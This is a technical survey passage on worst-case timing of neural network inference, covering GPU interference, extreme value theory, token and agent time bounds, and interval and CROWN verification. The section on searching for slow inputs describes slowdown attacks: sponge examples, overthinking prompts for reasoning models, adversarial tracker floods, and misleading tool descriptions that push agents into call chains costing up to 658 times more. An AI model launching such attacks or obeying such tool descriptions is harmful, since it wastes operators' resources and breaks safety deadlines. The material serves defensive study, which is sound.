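With the CPU 25% busy, the mean execution time was a third of the deadline, yet at least one pass in 100 was late. A fully busy CPU disrupted timing slightly less than one at 75%, so testers can't find the worst case simply by setting every load to its maximum. No class probability changed by more than 0.025 in 107,500 passes, and both versions would have been acceptable in an accuracy test.

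The comparison between GPU and CPU is weaker evidence because the two versions also differ in software library and number format, and only the GPU times include preparing the image. The CPU figures stop at the 99th percentile, which leaves out the slowest 50 of every 5,000 passes.

In the same experiment, up to four other networks ran on the GPU without affecting the first. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) had much less success on a closely related board, the Jetson Orin Nano. They tested three NVIDIA mechanisms for sharing a GPU. The Multi-Process Service lets programs run side by side but doesn't isolate them. Multi-Instance GPU splits both the processing units and the memory in hardware, but only on certain GPU models. Green Contexts reserve multiprocessors for each program but leave the memory shared.

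For each network, Martín and colleagues looked for the highest rate at which it met every deadline in three batches of 1,000 passes. They then ran one copy at that rate while increasing the rate of a second copy. On the A100, a large general-purpose GPU, Multi-Instance GPU kept late passes near zero for medium-sized networks, but the largest networks had some. On the Orin Nano, Green Contexts gave little protection. With both halves of the GPU busy, the board came close to its 20-watt limit and the GPU's clock dropped to about half speed. Nearly all the late passes disappeared on a bigger board with more spare power.

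Nothing like this appeared in the medical experiment, probably because its network needed the GPU for only about a tenth of the time, whereas Martín and colleagues ran theirs at full load. The power supply is also shared, even when the multiprocessors are divided up.

Measurements from one board may not apply to another of the same model. Hapka and Ernst (2025), in *Managing Timing Uncertainties in Worst-Case Design of Machine Learning Applications*, give examples from Intel embedded computers and NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier, and attribute the differences to chip manufacturing. They propose a remedy from avionics called Timing Diversity. Safety-critical systems often run the same job on several computers in case one fails, so when one computer is late, the system can use the result from another that finished on time. Hapka and Ernst conclude that this makes fast boards such as the Xavier safe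 to use, which improves performance nearly sixfold.

The benefit of the extra computers depends on whether their delays are independent. If each of two computers is late once in 10,000 passes and the delays are independent, both are late on the same pass only once in 100 million. An input that is slow to process on every chip would make both late together, so the second computer would help little.

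### Scheduling by recent measurements

Babaei and Chantem (2025), in *DARIS*, do without a WCET. DARIS is a scheduler for several networks on one GPU, and its designers considered WCET estimates too pessimistic for networks that run side by side. It splits each network into stages (four for the image classifier ResNet) and uses the longest of each stage's last five times. If $e_j(i)$ is the time of stage $j$ in run $i$, the estimate before run $t$ is

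$$\hat{T}(t) = \sum_j \max\{e_j(t-5), \dots, e_j(t-1)\}.$$

The scheduler uses the estimate to give each stage a share of the deadline and to decide whether it can accept another low-priority job. Stages of high-priority jobs always run before the rest.

An estimate from five runs is easy to exceed. If a stage's times vary independently, the next one has a one-in-six chance of being the longest of the six. The estimated total is slightly harder to exceed, because the stages seldom all peak in the same run. In the setting with the highest throughput, the estimate was usually accurate, but in the setting with the most missed deadlines, runs often took longer than estimated. Using more runs would raise the estimates, but Babaei and Chantem found that it also lowered throughput.

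Babaei and Chantem tested DARIS with about 1.5 times the work the GPU could handle. No high-priority job missed its deadline in the main experiments. Of the low-priority jobs the scheduler accepted, fewer than 7% were late under the sharing method with the best throughput, and up to 25% were late under the worst method. When high-priority work alone exceeded the GPU's capacity, the number of late high-priority jobs rose sharply. Babaei and Chantem offer no guarantee and intend DARIS for soft real-time systems.

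### Extreme value theory

Nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion running time directly from a few thousand runs. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, offers a way to extrapolate. In the block maxima method, the engineer divides the measured runs into blocks of, say, 100 and keeps only the longest run in each. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably rescaled, settles down as the blocks get larger, it has to take the form

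$$G(x) = \exp\left(-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right).$$

$G(x)$ is the probability that the longest run in a block takes at most $x$. The location $\mu$ sets roughly where the maxima lie, the scale $\sigma$ sets how far they spread, and the shape $\xi$ sets how slowly the tail decays. The formula applies where the square bracket is positive. When $\xi = 0$, it becomes $\exp(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\sigma})$.

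The engineer fits the three numbers to the maxima and then solves for the time that a block exceeds with probability $p$:

$$x_p = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(\left[-\ln(1-p)\right]^{-\xi} - 1\right), \qquad \text{or} \quad x_p = \mu - \sigma \ln\left(-\ln(1-p)\right) \text{ if } \xi = 0.$$

Suppose the location is 10 ms, the scale is 0.1 ms and $p$ is $10^{-9}$. With shape 0, the answer is 10 + 0.1 × 20.7, or about 12.1 ms. With shape 0.2, the term $(10^{-9})^{-0.2}$ equals 63.1, and the answer is 10 + 0.5 × 62.1, or about 41 ms.

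| Shape | Exceeded by one block in 1,000 | Exceeded by one block in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 10.5 ms | 10.9 ms |
| 0 | 10.7 ms | 12.1 ms |
| 0.1 | 11.0 ms | 16.9 ms |
| 0.2 | 11.5 ms | 41.0 ms |

At one block in 1,000, which a large test campaign could check, the four tails lie within a millisecond of each other. At one in a billion, the highest answer is almost four times the lowest. A program with a 20 ms deadline would pass or fail according to a number that the measurements barely pin down. (These probabilities are per block. With 100 independent runs in a block, the probability for a single run is about a hundredth as large.)

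A negative shape means the times have a ceiling, which is 11 ms in the first row. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) reports shapes between −0.12 and −0.08 for a system that estimates people's posture from radar. The fits used 10,000 frames per setting and a related method that keeps every run above a threshold instead of the block maxima. The one-in-a-million times were only 0.4 to 1.3 ms above a much simpler estimate, the 99.9th percentile plus 5%. A ceiling makes sense for a program whose loops have fixed limits, but the paper presents the result as an observation about its test data, not a proof.

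### Conditions, criticisms and replies

The extrapolation is valid only if the runs are stationary, meaning the pattern of times stays the same throughout the test. A chip that slows down halfway because it reaches its power limit breaks this condition. The basic theory also requires the runs to be independent of each other. Finally, the runs must represent the inputs and platform states the program will meet in service. Sinha and colleagues saw no 98 ms stall when the other cores were quiet, and a curve fitted to those runs would not have predicted one.

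In *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, Takano (2026) checked the conditions for extrapolation and then declined to extrapolate, which is rare. The scan matcher comes from Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, and finds the car's position by matching laser scans to a map. It isn't a neural network. Takano timed 18 sessions of 1,000 runs. The correlation between a run's time and those of the runs shortly before it reached 0.74, while independent runs would give about 0.03. One of the 18 fitted curves also failed to match the data it was fitted to.

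Takano therefore published only high-water marks, 988 ms for the original program and 611 ms for a rewritten one, both far above the 100 ms between scans. These came from inputs designed to make the programs run slowly. On the easiest of the test inputs, the median was 7.7 ms, so the choice of inputs changed the time more than a hundredfold. One of the rejected fits gave an estimate 6.5% above the longest measured run. Takano uses this reasonable-looking result to warn against judging a fit by its appearance.

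Small samples can make timing estimates unreliable even for probabilities as high as 5%. *Statistical Analysis for Energy-Efficient Satellite Edge Computing with Latency Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that fits a curve to measured network times and then picks a clock speed at which 5% of the results should be late. With few measurements, the curve tended to underestimate the tail, so the method picked too low a speed and well over 5% of the results were late.

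Statisticians have extended extreme value theory to runs that influence their neighbours, provided that the series is stationary. If slow runs come in clusters of about four, for instance, a block of 100 behaves roughly like 25 independent runs, and the engineer can correct for that. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, accept that the theory gives highly reliable estimates when its conditions hold. They object that the engineer has to choose where the tail begins, with no definitive rule for doing so.

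Another defence of probabilistic estimates is that a single worst case may be useless. The running time of driving software depends heavily on how many objects are in view, and *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that designers can therefore seldom act on a single worst case. That is a reason to want probabilities, but it doesn't make a particular estimate correct. The hardest criticism to answer is still that the measured runs may not be representative, because no statistical correction can account for a condition that nobody tested.

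Toba and colleagues avoid the choice of a tail by using an inequality that holds for any distribution of running times $X$:

$$P(X \ge b) \le \frac{E(X^k)}{b^k}.$$

$E(X^k)$ is the average of the $k$-th power of the running time. With $k = 1$ and an average of 10 ms, the bound on the time exceeded at most once in a billion runs is $10^{10}$ ms, or almost four months. Higher powers give far tighter bounds, and an existing method takes the tightest one over all values of $k$. For one Autoware program with a few very slow runs, though, that method's estimate of the time exceeded at most once in 1,000 runs was still about twice the longest measured time. Toba and colleagues got tighter estimates by replacing the power with functions that level off, so that extreme runs count for less. The inequality holds for the true average, but the engineer only has the average of the test runs, so this estimate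 can also be too low if the tests missed the slow conditions.

### Removing the causes of variation

Hardware designers can remove much of the uncertainty at its source. One source is the bus that cores share to reach memory. On a time-division bus, the cores take fixed turns. With four cores and turns of 10 cycles, a core that has just missed its turn waits 30 cycles for the next one, whatever the others are doing, so its WCET no longer depends on their programs. However, each core gets only a quarter of the bandwidth, even when the other three have nothing to send. T-CREST, the research platform that includes the Patmos processor, uses fixed turns on its on-chip network.

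Caches also make execution times uncertain. A scratchpad, a small, fast memory whose contents are controlled by software, avoids this uncertainty because the analyser doesn't have to predict cache hits and misses.

Each worker core in the *MultiVic* chip can access only its own private scratchpad memory. A separate management core moves data between the scratchpads and the main memory on a schedule completed before the program starts. Each scratchpad has two ports, so transfers don't delay the worker. Since the workers share nothing and the design has no timing anomalies, an analyst can bound each part separately and combine the results.

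Main memory remains the exception because its access times vary, so the schedule has to reserve the longest time each transfer could take. If a transfer usually needs 8 microseconds but can need 10, the schedule allows 10, and a worker waiting for the data usually sits idle for the extra 2.

The designers tested several versions on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, by multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices 100 times on each. The running times varied very little compared with the median. The designers attribute the variation to the main memory. The variation grew with the number of cores, because smaller pieces of the matrix mean more transfers. The result is encouraging, but it is a measurement, not a worst-case bound. The test also started each step as soon as the previous one had finished, whereas the designers recommend fixed starting times for whole networks. They can't run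 whole networks until they have written a compiler, which they plan to do.

### The cost in speed

The eight-core version of MultiVic needed a median of 729 million cycles, or 4.33 seconds at its highest clock speed. That is about half a billion operations a second. *Robust DNN Partitioning and Resource Allocation Under Uncertain Inference Time* (Nan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that the image classifier GoogLeNet needs 3 billion operations and takes about 0.8 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. At MultiVic's rate, one image would take about six seconds. Part of the gap arises because the FPGA runs at a much lower clock speed than an ordinary processor, but nobody has yet measured how much is due to designing the hardware for predictable timing.

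Keeping programs apart on a GPU can reduce throughput. DARIS ran the ResNet50 classifier 498 times a second when networks could share multiprocessors, but 374 times a second when each group of networks had its own multiprocessors. Babaei and Chantem also mention Clockwork, an earlier system that makes execution times predictable by running one network at a time, which also lowers throughput.

Making timing predictable doesn't always make a system slower. In Sinha and colleagues' design, the GPU runs a loop without the CPU, checking for new sensor data, running the network and passing on the result. The memory layout and clock speed are fixed, and the operations run strictly one after another. Under the same background load that had produced the 98 ms stall, the slowest pass took at most 0.086 ms longer than the fastest for each of the five networks tested. In a camera system, the longest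 measured delay from lens to screen fell from 18.8 to 13.4 ms, and the average fell too. These measurements still don't guarantee an upper bound, and the GPU's own caches and memory continue to cause some variation, especially when several loops run at once.

MultiVic's schedule also requires the order and size of all the neural network's data transfers to be the same for every input. Standard image networks meet this condition, but a network that skips part of its work on easy images does not, and its designers would need further assumptions to fix a schedule in advance.

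## Models whose running time depends on their input

A plain feed-forward network does the same arithmetic for every input, so its running time $T(x,s)$ varies mainly with the platform state $s$. Many newer models do less work on easy inputs or run until they meet an unpredictable condition. For these models, the input $x$ can change the running time far more than a cache miss or a busy bus.

### Where the amount of work varies

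An early-exit network has extra classifiers partway through and stops at the first one whose confidence, usually the highest probability for any class, exceeds a preset threshold (*Weaponizing the Exit*, 2026). Suppose a network has three stages of 4 ms each, and its designers add a 0.5 ms check after the first and second. If 70% of images exit at the first check, 20% at the second and 10% run to the end, the average time falls from 12 ms to 6.25 ms. But the worst-case bound rises from 12 ms to 13 ms, because the hardest images go through all three stages and both checks.

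Object detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes for each object. A filter called non-maximum suppression compares the boxes and removes the duplicates. Comparing every pair of $n$ boxes takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, so 100 boxes need 4,950 and 10,000 boxes need about 50 million. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports that the filtering time grows quadratically once the number of boxes passes a threshold. *Overload* (2023) reports that few researchers had looked at filtering time because they measured speed with clean images on fast GPUs, where filtering takes almost no time.

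A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of the input to only a few of them. The number of experts per piece is usually fixed, so the total arithmetic hardly changes. But the experts may be on different GPUs, and if the router sends everything to the same few experts, most of the GPUs sit idle until the busy ones finish. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of deliberate slow-downs, cites an input that made the open model Mixtral-8x7B 3.06 times slower in this way.

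A language model has the least predictable workload because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a special end marker. Unless a programmer limits the number of tokens, static analysis has no loop limit from which to calculate a worst-case running time.

### A time bound for generated text

Suppose the prompt has at most $I$ tokens and the program stops the model after at most $N$ new ones. The model first processes the whole prompt, which takes at most $P(I)$. It then produces the new tokens one by one, and each step has to take all the earlier tokens into account. If $d(c)$ is an upper bound on the time for one step with $c$ tokens of context, and neither $P$ nor $d$ decreases with length, then

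$$T \le P(I) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} d(I+i).$$

When the step time grows in a straight line, $d(c) = n + mc$, the sum becomes

$$nN + m\left(IN + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\right).$$

Kubwimana and Huang (2025), in *EdgeReasoning*, fitted this formula to measurements on a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles. For a model with 8 billion parameters, $n$ is about 0.10 seconds and $m$ about $7 \times 10^{-7}$ seconds. A 512-token prompt takes 0.43 seconds to process. The total is about 13 seconds with a cap of 128 tokens and about 101 seconds with a cap of 1,000. The growth with context accounts for only 0.7 of those 101 seconds, but it increases with the square of the cap. At 7,680 new tokens, it would account for 23 seconds of a total of 13 minutes, if the fit still held.

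These totals are estimates, since the constants describe typical steps. On 50 new questions, the predicted time for this model was off by 0.49% on average, but that average doesn't limit the largest error. A sound bound needs an upper limit on the time each step takes, and finding one for a GPU is the unsolved problem described in the previous section.

Designers of real-time systems that use language models have so far relied on measurements instead. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026), which describes a system that advises a human driver, sets each model's deadline to the longest of 300 measured runs. The deadlines were 186, 250 and 613 ms for versions of Llama 3 with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. These high-water marks are not bounds, because a later run could take longer. *TimelyLLM* (2024), a system that serves robots, divides answers into segments and estimates a maximum length for each.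 It then divides the number of remaining tokens by the recent generation speed and calls the result a WCET. This estimate is too low if the GPU later slows down.

### The memory of the attention cache

To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the program stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. Each layer stores one key and one value, both lists of numbers, for each of its key-value heads. For a model with 32 layers and 8 heads of dimension 128, using 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

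$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}.$$

The cache grows with each token and is largest at the last one (*Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees*, 2026), so for one request it takes at most 128 KiB times $I + N$, or 1 GiB at 8,192 tokens. The weights and working buffers need additional memory.

A server with 16 GiB free for caches can guarantee space for 16 simultaneous requests of 8,192 tokens each. If most requests end after 1,024 tokens, it could usually fit 128 of them, but it would run out of memory if enough of them turned out long. *Competitive Non-Clairvoyant KV-Cache Scheduling for LLM Inference* (2026) studies how to group requests of unknown length under a hard memory limit. One routing scheme in the survey by Gu and colleagues sorts requests by their token budgets, because reserving the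 maximum for every request would cut the number of simultaneous requests by a factor of 4 to 8.

### Agents that call tools and retry

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The result of each call joins the context, and the model then decides what to do next. Bounding the total time takes several more caps: $K$ on the number of rounds, $L$ on the tokens in each tool result, $r$ on the retries and a timeout $\tau$ on every attempt. If each round consists of one model call and one tool call,

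$$T \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ P(I_k) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} d(I_k+i) + (1+r)\,\tau \right], \qquad I_k = I_1 + (k-1)(N+L).$$

The 8-billion-parameter model on the Orin might be limited to 10 rounds, each with at most 500 new tokens and one tool call that returns at most 500 tokens, with a 30-second timeout and two retries. Generation can then take about 500 seconds and the tool calls 900, so the bound is over 23 minutes. The context can grow to about 10,000 tokens, which need 1.2 GiB of cache at 128 KiB per token. An easy task might need only three rounds of 200 tokens, with tool calls that take 2 seconds each, and finish in just over a minute.

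The timeout matters because the tools often have no time bound of their own. *CacheWise* (2026), a memory manager for coding agents, predicts only the order in which paused sessions will resume, because tool running times vary too much to predict exactly. Agents that can start other agents also need a limit on how many they start. If each may start three more, down to four levels below the first, one request can lead to 121 agents, including the first.

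Limiting the length of each answer does not limit the total length of a chain of calls. In one attack described in the survey by Gu and colleagues, misleading tool descriptions led agents to make chains of calls that used more than 60,000 tokens and cost up to 658 times as much per query. The agents still completed their tasks, so a test of task success would not have detected the problem.

### Searching for slow inputs

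Security researchers have searched for inputs that slow models down, usually by making small changes to ordinary inputs and measuring the time or energy used. The best-known early work introduced sponge examples in 2021. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), sponge examples raised the energy use and running time of language models about 30 times, and one increased the response time of a commercial translation service from about 1 ms to several seconds. The effect on image classifiers was much weaker. A later study found that their energy use rose by at most about 3%, and it could not reproduce the original results.

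In language models, much of the increase came from longer outputs. A later team changed a single character or token in the input and slowed three translation systems by 85% to 3,153% on a CPU. Of the 1,455 public translation models the team examined, 1,370 had an output limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. The possible slow-down therefore depended largely on how this limit was set.

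The survey by Gu and colleagues gives times before and after for several other parts of a system:

| Part attacked | What the time covers | Ordinary inputs | Searched-for inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early exits, CIFAR-10 images | Device and cloud | 0.5 ms | about 11 ms |
| Early exits, Tiny ImageNet images | Device and cloud | 7.4 ms | about 11 ms |
| Box filter of a YOLOv5 detector | Whole detector | 15.2 ms | 41.4 ms |
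| ByteTrack object tracker | Tracking only | 3.27 ms | 139.90 ms |

The first two rows come from DeepSloth, the attack that *A Panda?* (2020) introduced. DeepSloth removed 90–100% of the benefit of early exits, while one fixed change applied to every image removed 5–45%. Both image sets ended up at about 11 ms, but one slowed down 22-fold and the other 1.5-fold, because more of the first set's ordinary images had been exiting early.

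The attack in the third row raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000. It also made the detector lose 82% of its original detections, so an accuracy test would have caught it. There is good reason to doubt that such attacks matter much in practice. Monteuuis and colleagues tested four of them and found that they stopped working when the detector's version or size changed. They also timed the filter at the largest number of boxes a detector can pass to it, which comes much closer to a worst-case argument than timing sample images does. On a GPU, the filter always took less than 100 ms. On a CPU, it could take 2 seconds with YOLOv5, which passes on up to 25,000 boxes, but stayed under 500 ms with YOLOv8, which passes on at most 8,000.

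A large slow-down in one stage may also have little effect on the whole. If a stage normally takes a fraction $f$ of the total time and becomes $A$ times slower, the total time is multiplied by $1 + f(A-1)$. In a separate test of the tracker attack, tracking became 453.8 times slower and the whole camera system 28.4 times slower, which is consistent with tracking normally taking about 6% of the total time.

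Some newer detectors have no box filter and always compute a fixed number of predictions. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attacked three of them on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors' own running times stayed within 1% of normal, but the false detections slowed the tracker behind them. When each pixel could change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, a system with the ByteTrack tracker became 1.09 to 1.47 times slower and met every 33 ms deadline. With a limit of 32 levels, the worst combination of detector and tracker became 13.54 times slower and missed every deadline.

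Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can slow down even more. They may write at length even for 2 + 3, according to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), and *OverThink* (2025) notes that they can use more than seven times as many tokens as other models on the same task. The attack in *OverThink* increased the number of reasoning tokens by a factor of up to 46 while the answers stayed correct. Another attack produced an average of 18,759 tokens per answer, 6 to 7 times the normal number. Its widely quoted factor of 286.7 is the ratio of the output's length to that of the attacker's short prompt, so it doesn't measure the slow-down.

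*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that text the researchers had searched for, when placed in a robot's view, made three vision-language models 2.23 to 2.72 times slower. Arbitrary long text, used as a control, changed the time by a factor of only 0.97 to 1.04. Testing only with arbitrary text would therefore have missed the slowdown.

Many of these searches relied on full access to the model, and inputs like these may never occur by accident. Their likelihood matters for a probabilistic WCET, but a worst-case bound must cover them if they are allowed, however unlikely they are. The longest running time found by a search is only a high-water mark, because a better search might find a slower input.

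### Caps on candidates and tokens

The simplest way to restore a bound is to limit the amount of work, but the limit has to come before the time-consuming step. A popular software library for YOLO detectors keeps at most 300 detections per image by default, but it applies this limit after the filter has compared the boxes, so the limit doesn't shorten the filtering. The library also limits the number of boxes entering the filter to 30,000, which bounds the filtering only very loosely. Lowering that limit to 1,000 would guarantee at most 499,500 comparisons.

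The 300-detection limit helps the tracker, which receives its input from the filter, but the tracker also stores objects from earlier frames. If it keeps each one for 30 frames after it was last detected, 300 false detections per frame can build up to about 9,000 stored objects. TrackShield, a defence described by Gu and colleagues, caps how many old and new objects the tracker compares. This cap alone cut the tracking time under attack from 139.90 ms to 12.62 ms, and also deleting suspicious objects cut it to 6.27 ms. The defence hardly helped with a different tracker, because almost all of the 10.94 seconds went into a step before the cap.

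Caps can also discard real objects. In the *TrackFlood* experiments, Gu and colleagues capped the number of detections passed to the tracker, which brought the total time back to within 3% of normal. For one detector, the cap that achieved this let through only 42% of the detections in unaltered images.

For text, a cap on output also caps the work of generating it, since each token takes one step. The program has to enforce the cap. When Kubwimana and Huang asked a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to answer in 128 words, it produced four times as many tokens as it did with a hard cut-off. Training a model to respect token budgets makes long answers rarer but does not rule them out. A small model trained this way stayed within its budgets in their tests, but often used far fewer tokens than allowed, with fewer than 50 out of 256.

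A token limit can stop a model before it finishes its answer. With a limit of 128 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model was 34% less accurate than an ordinary model of the same size. But the 14-billion-parameter model with a 256-token limit was about as accurate as the smaller one without a limit, and took 21 seconds per question instead of 87. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) also cites evidence that longer reasoning can lower accuracy. A well-chosen limit may therefore reduce average accuracy only slightly, but the program must still handle questions on which the model runs out of tokens before it reaches a conclusion.

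### Constant work and anytime answers

Another option is to do the maximum work every time. An early-exit network can run all its layers for every image, and a detector can pad its list of boxes with dummies up to the cap. The running time then no longer indicates how hard the input was, but every input requires as much work as the worst one, and the platform still causes some variation in running time.

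Anytime inference keeps a usable answer ready at every moment, so the system can stop the model whenever it has to. Kuhse, Buschjäger and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)*, contrast this with contract algorithms, which must be given the time budget in advance and may have no answer if stopped sooner. They added up to 15 exit points to a YOLO detector. In the original layout, the first good answer came only after about a third of the network had run. A rearranged layout gives one earlier, but its final accuracy is slightly lower.

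A guarantee of having an answer in time is weak by itself. Kuhse and colleagues point out that any model becomes an anytime model if it returns a default answer, such as an empty list of objects, until it has finished. Their definition also requires that answers get no worse with time, but only on average, so a later answer for a single image can be worse than an earlier one. Stopping the model takes time too, and if the program cannot react until a GPU function finishes, bounding the response time requires a bound on the longest-running such function.

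### A radar system with a bound for each profile

*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* combines several of these ideas in PRISM, the radar system whose fitted tails came up earlier. It runs on a Raspberry Pi 5 and has five operating profiles. Each profile fixes how much of the radar data to process in detail and how many people to handle. In slightly simplified form, the time bound for profile $p$ is

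$$T_p \le \frac{c_1 V + c_2\,\rho_p V + c_3 M_p w}{F} + T_{\text{switch}}.$$

$V$ is the number of cells in a radar frame, $\rho_p$ is the fraction processed in detail, $M_p$ is the maximum number of people, and $w$ is the fixed work per person. $F$ is the processor's speed, $T_{\text{switch}}$ is the time to change profiles, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants for resource use, measured on the device.

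| Profile | Most people | Predicted bound | Longest measured time | Average joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Light | 1 | 13.8 ms | 11.9 ms | 99.4 mm |
| Light | 2 | 22.4 ms | 20.1 ms | 82.7 mm |
| Balanced | 3 | 33.6 ms | 30.8 ms | 62.3 mm |
| Precise | 4 | 44.2 ms | 41.4 ms | 55.2 mm |
| Ultra-Precise | 5 | 54.8 ms | 51.8 ms | 51.2 mm |

Before each frame, PRISM picks the most accurate profile whose bound fits the deadline, or drops the frame if none does. With a 45 ms deadline it picks Precise, and no frame in the main test was late. The test recordings showed at most three people, so the last two profiles never ran at their full limits.

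The designers also tried a version that does a constant amount of work because it uses a fixed grid of regions instead of searching for people. Its average time rose only from 27.1 ms with one person to 28.3 ms with three, while the normal version's rose from 16.2 to 33.6 ms. But the grid didn't line up with where people stood, and with three people the average error rose from 57.8 to 88.7 mm.

The formula limits the amount of work, but its constants come from measurements, so the bounds are not proven. The designers' extrapolation to one frame in a million exceeds the deadline in four of the five settings they tested. When programs on the other three cores heavily loaded both the memory and the caches, 2.1% of frames were late. In a test on other recordings, the Balanced profile took up to 34.1 ms, above its predicted bound of 33.6 ms.

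That last test had four people in view, one more than the profile allows. PRISM kept the three with the strongest reflections, and the share of people it found fell to 78%. The person it drops is likely to be far away or nearly still. This matters for detecting falls in bathrooms, one of its intended uses, because the person lying still may be the one who needs help.

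## How a proof about a network's outputs is computed

A system that always answers on time can still give a dangerous answer. To rule this out, most verifiers calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's output $f(x)$ and show that everything between them lies in the acceptable set $Y$. They treat the network as a function on real numbers, and many ignore the rounding that occurs when a computer runs it.

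A feed-forward network is hard to verify only because of its ReLUs. Without them, the network would be a single linear function, and its largest value over a box of inputs would lie at a corner that is easy to find. Each ReLU changes the function's slope where its node switches between zero and a positive value, and the verifier has to account for every such change that the allowed inputs can reach.

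### Three small functions

Three functions of one input $x$ between −1 and 1 are enough to show how the main methods differ:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad w = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac{x}{2}, \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

The first is the toy network that computes |x|, so its maximum is 1. The second equals |x|/2, so its minimum is 0. The third is always 0. This example is contrived, but larger networks contain less obvious versions of the same problem.

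Interval propagation bounds each node separately. It gives $y \le 2$ because it adds the two nodes' maxima, although no single $x$ produces both. For $w$, it subtracts the upper bound on $x/2$, which is 0.5, from the lower bound on the ReLU, which is 0, and gets a lower bound of −0.5.

Linear bounds keep track of $x$. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Replacing both nodes of $y$ with this line gives

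$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1.$$

The two $x$ terms cancel, which leaves the true maximum.

The lower bound on $w$ uses a line below ReLU instead. Any line $\alpha z$ with a slope between 0 and 1 works and gives $w \ge (\alpha - \tfrac12)x$. With slope 0, the smallest value of the right-hand side is −0.5, no better than the interval bound. With slope 0.5, the right-hand side is always 0, which is the true minimum of $w$.

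No slope makes the upper bound on $g$ tight enough. At $x = 0$, the upper line allows the first node to be 0.5 while the lower line allows the second to be 0, so the bound can't go below 0.5. This happens because the method doesn't keep track of the fact that the two nodes always have the same value.

Splitting the inputs at $x = 0$ solves all three problems. For positive $x$, ReLU(x) is $x$, and for negative $x$ it is 0, so each function is linear on each half and the linear bounds are exact.

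| Method | Upper bound on $y$ | Lower bound on $w$ | Upper bound on $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervals | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, best lower slope | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Split at 0, then linear bounds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting tightens interval bounds more slowly. On the half from 0 to 1, the interval bound for $w$ is still −0.5, because interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x) and $x/2$ separately. Repeatedly halving the piece next to zero halves the error each time but never removes it.

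### Bounds through many layers

Interval propagation extends easily to a full network. If the values entering a layer lie within $r$ of a centre $c$, the weighted sums lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc + b$, where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. The verifier applies ReLU to both ends of each range and moves on to the next layer. This takes about as much computation as a couple of ordinary passes. But the error grows exponentially with the number of layers, according to work cited in *CTBENCH*, a comparison of ways to train verifiable networks (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024).

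CROWN, a widely used method from 2018, carries linear bounds instead, and works backwards from the output. Suppose a ReLU's input $z$ can lie anywhere between $l$ and $u$. If $l$ is at least 0 or $u$ is at most 0, the node is stable, meaning that it stays on one side of its bend, and needs no approximation. Otherwise,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

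To find an upper bound on the output, CROWN writes it as a weighted sum of the nodes in the last hidden layer. It replaces each node with a positive weight with its upper line and each node with a negative weight with its lower line. It then writes every $z$ in terms of the layer before and repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear expression $a^\top x + c$. To calculate its largest value over a box, CROWN sets each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if the coefficient is negative.

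The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so the verifier must bound every hidden node before it can bound the output. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes two ways to get these bounds. CROWN-IBP uses interval propagation, which is fast, while full CROWN uses its own backward passes, which take longer but usually give tighter lines.

CROWN's default rule sets the lower slope to 1 if $u$ is at least $-l$, and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the two lines, but the smallest area doesn't always give the best bound on the output, as $w$ shows. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) explains. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop the search at any time and use the best bound found so far.

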